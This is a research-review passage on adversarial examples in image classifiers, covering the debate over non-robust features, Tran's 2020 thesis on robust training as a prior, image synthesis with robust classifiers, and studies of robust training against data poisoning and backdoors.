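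Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He searched for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the right answer. These perturbations, which changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. For a standard attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment, training on standard adversarial examples gave 23.7% accuracy on ordinary images, while training on his gave 2.5%.

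Nakkiran also built a problem with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The task was to tell black squares from white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand pixel changes of 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels too, changes of 0.01 were enough to fool it on almost every test image. The cause in this case was overfitting, which was the older explanation for adversarial examples.

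The authors replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that some adversarial examples will remain after the bugs are fixed. That is a weaker claim than their title suggests. They saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because his examples did not fool other networks and other networks learned nothing from them. Nakkiran also objected that their definition of non-robust features is vacuous, because every dataset has such features under it. The authors conceded only, in reply to Goh, that the field needs a more precise definition.

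Nakkiran also connects the paper to data poisoning in his comment. If a network can learn from perturbations while ignoring what an image shows, an attacker could poison the training data by perturbing the images and leaving every label correct. He calculates from the paper's figures that imperceptible changes to every CIFAR-10 training image could make the trained network output the attacker's chosen wrong class 43.7% of the time. Unlike a backdoor, this attack would show up in ordinary testing.

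Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept the 18,768 images it mislabeled, unaltered and with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the labels themselves carry information about what the first network learned, and that the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is a special case of this.

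Tran and his coauthors answered that this transfer of features was exactly what they had proposed. If the first network calls green pictures "frog", its mistakes teach the next network that frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds, which is true. They also pointed to Nakkiran's dataset, whose labels match the first network's predictions just as well but teach a new network almost nothing useful. This is a good answer to the idea that a new network can learn useful features from any labels a trained network produces. Wallace is still right that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations.

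The remaining comments were less critical. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks saw non-robust features as one case of models' known tendency to rely on superficial patterns that may not hold elsewhere. They wanted researchers to look beyond tiny pixel changes, noting that training models to resist such changes had cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Tran and his co-authors agreed with the wider goal, but said most researchers had blamed this brittleness on flaws in the models and expected better models to fix it.

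Reiichiro Nakano studied style transfer, in which a network repaints a photograph in the style of a given picture. Style transfer had worked well with an older network called VGG but not with ResNets, and Nakano found that robust training made it work with a ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues responded by measuring individual layers, and found that VGG's early layers are almost as robust as those of a robustly trained ResNet. Style transfer relies mainly on early layers, so this may explain why it works well with VGG.

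### Later tests and rival explanations

The mislabelled-image result has held up, but the robustified dataset has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Networks trained on the mislabelled images scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. A network trained on robustified images was 42.2% accurate when attackers could change pixels by 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a normal network. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a robustly trained network.

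Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had also found that models trained on the robustified data were weak under stronger attacks, and suggested that robust features alone may not make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues explain the weakness differently. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 still worked by changing features of the data, so they conclude that the robustified images must have contained non-robust features, which normal training picked up again. Either way, the 2019 procedure removed non-robust features less effectively than the 2019 paper claimed.

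Crawford and colleagues also estimated how many adversarial examples are bugs in Nakkiran's sense. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts, on the assumption that a pattern in the data would affect the copies too. They counted an example as a bug if it changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. Bugs made up about 40% of successful attacks at 3/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the researchers think there is no sharp line between the two kinds.

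They then used a training method that smooths out sharp dips in the loss, where bugs tend to occur. At 3/255, the share of bugs fell from 40% to 16%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. This is close to a direct test of what the authors had told Nakkiran, and the result supports their claim.

Non-robust features may not be real properties of the objects in the pictures. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares them to lens flares, which can be useful for prediction even though the camera produces them. Li and colleagues tested whether other kinds of training could use these features. They trained networks on sets of robust and non-robust images, with and without labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, networks trained with labels on non-robust images kept 65% of the accuracy that the original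 images gave. With contrastive learning, which uses no labels and teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, they kept only 7%. For robust images, the figures were 88% with labels and 78% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. These results do not refute the 2019 definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label, but they make the features look less like general facts about the objects.

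Other researchers look for the cause in how networks store information. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different features then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Normal inputs activate few features, so this interference is small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their combined interference activates the wrong one.

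In small artificial networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis found that networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and that robust training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real image classifier, so their evidence there was only indirect. For example, a strong attack nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage of a ResNet18. They suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the perturbations contain interfering mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this. If they are right, the two accounts overlap, since the perturbations would still carry information that helps classify ordinary images.

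In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. They present their account as a complement to the 2019 one. In their artificial networks, they could predict the attacks almost exactly from the arrangement of the features. The share of attacks that transferred from one network to another rose from 5% to 98% as the two networks' arrangements became more alike. Networks trained on similar data tend to arrange their features similarly, which gives a more detailed reason for transfer than the 2019 paper did.

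In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) revived the older explanation from high dimensions in a new form. They estimated the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a normal CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural photographs of a class occupy only about 20 dimensions. Such a set fills so much of the space that almost any image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but this correlation does not show whether high dimension causes the vulnerability or results from reliance on non-robust features. Even the most robust networks in the study had sets of far higher dimension than natural photographs, and all are still much easier to fool with small perturbations than people are.

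## Robust training as a prior, the 2020 thesis and the record since

If ordinary networks rely on patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse, robust training should push a network towards different patterns as well as block attacks. Tran built his doctoral thesis, *Building and using robust representations in image classification* (May 2020), on this idea. In the abstract, he describes robust training as a prior, an assumption that the designer builds into a model before it sees any data. Convolutional layers, for example, apply the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The robust prior rules out features that change when someone perturbs the image slightly.

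This gives the permitted set S in the training formula a second use. In security work, S describes what an attacker may do, while as part of a prior it describes which differences between images the network should ignore. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if people do not notice the changes in S, a network trained to ignore them should use features closer to the ones people use. Tran, Engstrom, Tsipras, Ilyas and Santurkar contributed equally, and Mądry was the sixth author. The same six people wrote the paper on image synthesis, again with equal contributions from all but Mądry. Tran's thesis abstract lists the same applications as the two papers, including feature visualisation and image synthesis.

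### Rebuilding an image from its representation

A ResNet-50, the network in both papers, reduces a photograph of 150,528 numbers to a representation R(x) of 2,048. To find out what those 2,048 numbers retain, Engstrom and colleagues used the procedure that also produced the "robustified" training set. Starting from a source image x₁, they looked for a change δ that would give it the representation of a target image x₂:

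$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

They solved this by gradient descent on the pixels. The procedure's only information about the target is its representation, so any likeness to the target in the finished image must come from that representation.

With a normally trained network, the altered image still looked like the source, even though its representation nearly matched the target's. The image came to look like the target, though not an exact copy, when the network was robustly trained. The same happened when starting from different source images and even from random noise.

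The earlier example with two numbers shows why. The ordinary classifier gives the average member of class −1 a score of −5. Moving that input a distance of 0.25, almost entirely in the heavily weighted second number, raises its score to 5, the average for the other class. That distance is about an eighth of the 2.01 between the class averages. With the nearly equal robust weights, reaching the other class's average score takes a distance of 1.55. A real representation has thousands of components instead of a single score, but the same thing happens. In an ordinary network, gradient descent reaches the target representation by making a small change to the image that uses non-robust features. After robust training, most of these small changes no longer work, so the pixels have to change in ways that people can see.

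Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how far the image could move from the source. A small change was enough to bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network required a change much larger than the perturbations used in training. The formula for robust training only requires stability within a small set of permitted perturbations, so it does not guarantee this wider effect, which was found by experiment. The method also reconstructed images from classes absent from the network's training data, which suggests that the representation contains more than the little information needed to choose a label.

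The same approach can show what a single component of the representation responds to. The researchers started from a photograph or noise and changed the pixels to make one component as large as possible. In robust networks this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes, and a given component produced the same pattern from different starting images. In ordinary networks the results mostly looked meaningless. Earlier researchers had made such pictures clearer by adding rules about what natural images look like, but those rules make it hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the network or from the rules themselves. With robust networks, the patterns were recognisable without added rules. The team could also add stripes to an animal and leave the rest of the photograph largely intact by stopping as soon as the chosen component exceeded all the others.

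They could also blend two images by moving in a straight line between their representations and rebuilding an image at each point, which avoided the double-exposure effect of averaging pixels. The evidence for these results is mostly sample images, which readers have to judge by eye. The distance test is the main quantitative support.

### Making images with a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) worked with the network's final output instead of its representation. They chose a class and changed the pixels step by step to raise the network's score for it, which is the same computation as an attack aimed at a particular wrong label. This can succeed on an ordinary network with changes that nobody notices, but on a robust network it gives the image visible features of the chosen class.

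To generate a new image of class y, they first drew a random starting image x₀ from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of that class's training images. They then solved

$$\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x',y),$$

where L is the classifier's loss. For ImageNet they took 60 steps and let the image move an ℓ2 distance of up to 40, compared with 3 in robust training. The random start provides variety, since the same start always leads to the same image.

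They compared the results with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The table gives the Inception Score, which is high if a separate classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

| Source of images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN, the leading GAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
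| WGAN-GP, an earlier GAN | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score for ImageNet but came last for CIFAR-10. It did much worse than BigGAN on ImageNet when measured by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks, so the classifier used to compute the Inception Score is likely to be overconfident about them. The ImageNet win is therefore weak evidence of realism. The method still worked surprisingly well, given that the robust classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

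Inpainting, the repair of a damaged region, adds a penalty for changing the rest of the picture:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(x',y)+\lambda\,\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$$

The mask m is 1 in the damaged region and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The procedure needs the correct label y, which the classifier can usually predict from the damaged image. In the tests, the researchers replaced a 60-by-60-pixel square with the image's average colour. They judged the repairs by eye, and the failures they showed were either plausible but different from the original or obviously wrong.

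For super-resolution, the researchers enlarged a small image by repeating pixels, then changed it to raise the classifier's score for its class while keeping it close to the enlarged version. On images shrunk eightfold, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, was 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way to enlarge images smoothly. The difference corresponds to only about 5% less squared error. The researchers put more weight on sharpness, which they saw mainly in the parts of the image that identify its class.

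The method depends on what the classifier has learned. Santurkar and colleagues also turned images of horses into zebras, and zebras into horses, with a network trained to tell the two apart. One version, trained to resist limited changes to each pixel, apparently associated horses with blue sky and failed to turn zebras into horses. The researchers expected harder classification tasks to reduce this problem by forcing networks to learn more detailed features.

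### Later work on robust features

Later researchers kept the robust classifier but usually combined it with other tools. *MAGIC* (2022) credits Santurkar and colleagues with the first use of a robust classifier for image synthesis. Its method combines a "quasi-robust" classifier with a GAN that narrows down the possible images. The classifier is trained against smaller perturbations so that it stays accurate. Other groups used the invertibility of robust networks to remove noise from images and detect anomalies.

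Diffusion models turn noise into an image through many small steps, and a classifier's gradients can steer each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced the usual classifier with a robust one and reported better images. The diffusion model supplies the realism, which was the weak point of the 2019 method.

The idea that robust features resemble human ones also remained part of the group's work. Tsipras (2021) repeated it in his own MIT thesis, *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness*, and added that relying on different features can reduce accuracy. But the resemblance has limits, because Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli measured oversized class regions even in robust networks, which means many images can score highly without looking real.

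### Robust training and poisoned data

The thesis also connects robust training with Tran's first machine-learning subject, poisoned training data. In the abstract, Tran says that the robust prior "significantly helps in detecting data poisoning" in many cases, but he gives no figures and does not name the attacks. He presents this as a benefit of understanding a network's decisions, which also helps diagnose ordinary mistakes. By contrast, Tran and colleagues' spectral filter ranks images by a score and does not require anyone to interpret what the network has learned.

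The robust prior may not protect against backdoors, because it does not rule out a typical trigger, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. A network that must tolerate slight changes to every pixel can still learn to recognise a bright sticker in the corner of an image.

Weng, Lee and Wu found this problem in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They added small stickers to images of the target class and left the labels correct. Robust training raised the attack's success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. They argue that this happens because a network deprived of non-robust features depends more on robust ones, including the trigger. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer thought the paper's main claim would have been clearer if it had been the narrower point that robust networks more readily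 pick up triggers consistent with the class label, rather than a general trade-off.

Weng and colleagues also tested detection, which is closer to Tran's claim. They applied two methods, one of them spectral signatures, to robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10. When poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, one method's detection rates were 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2%, and the other's were 48.2%, 9.6% and 5.0%. Both methods therefore seem to have done about as well as picking images from the class at random. With ordinary training and false labels, the rates for the 50% attack were 81.6% and 100%. But the labels differed as well as the training, so robust training may not have caused the failure. In theory, spectral signatures should fail anyway when half the class is poisoned.

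Results were more favourable to the thesis for a different kind of defence, which reconstructs possible triggers from the trained network and then retrains the network to ignore them. Against a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, this defence left attack success at 39.3% after ordinary training with false labels, but at 1.2% after robust training with correct labels. On ImageNet the figures were 39.8% and 4.0%. The labels again differ along with the training method, but the result fits the evidence that features are easier to recover from robust networks.

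Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that how well adversarial training defends against a backdoor depends on the perturbations used. On CIFAR-10, when training changed each pixel by at most 12/255, a sticker attack still succeeded 100% of the time. At 16/255, its success fell close to zero, but accuracy on clean images dropped to about 70%. Training on images with slightly displaced pixels worked better, reducing attack success to 3.0% with 84.2% accuracy, probably because displacement distorts the sticker. Displacement did not work well against a faint pattern blended over the whole image, but training with pixel changes of at most 4/255 cut that attack's success from 98.5% to 4.6%.

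Because a defender does not know the trigger in advance, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of perturbation. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced attack success from 97.2% to 2.4%, but also reduced clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. Losing almost 13 points is a large sacrifice when the user does not know whether the data contain any poison.

Other results are similarly mixed. In the MNIST experiments of *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), an X-shaped trigger worked every time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after robust training. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) covers triggers that work on a network even though nobody poisoned its data. Robust training gave some protection against these but again noticeably reduced accuracy. Robust training did not reduce the success of the attack in *Towards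 Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) on any of three network designs, even though the attack uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, which robust training should be well suited to counter.

Most of these experiments test whether robust training prevents a backdoor, while Tran's claim is about finding the poisoned data. A trigger could be easier for an investigator to see because the network has learned it thoroughly. The trigger-reconstruction results are consistent with this, but the detection results provide no evidence that robust training helps methods that score individual images.

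### After the PhD

Neither ML Anthology nor Mądry's selected papers include any work by Tran from after 2019. There is no readily available public record of a job or further research after his PhD.

Tran does not give his own view of AI safety in any readily available talk, post or interview. The thesis abstract sets the goal of making representations "more robust and human-aligned", but "human-aligned" there refers to how closely a network's features match what people see in an image, so the phrase doesn't show what he thinks about the risks of advanced AI.
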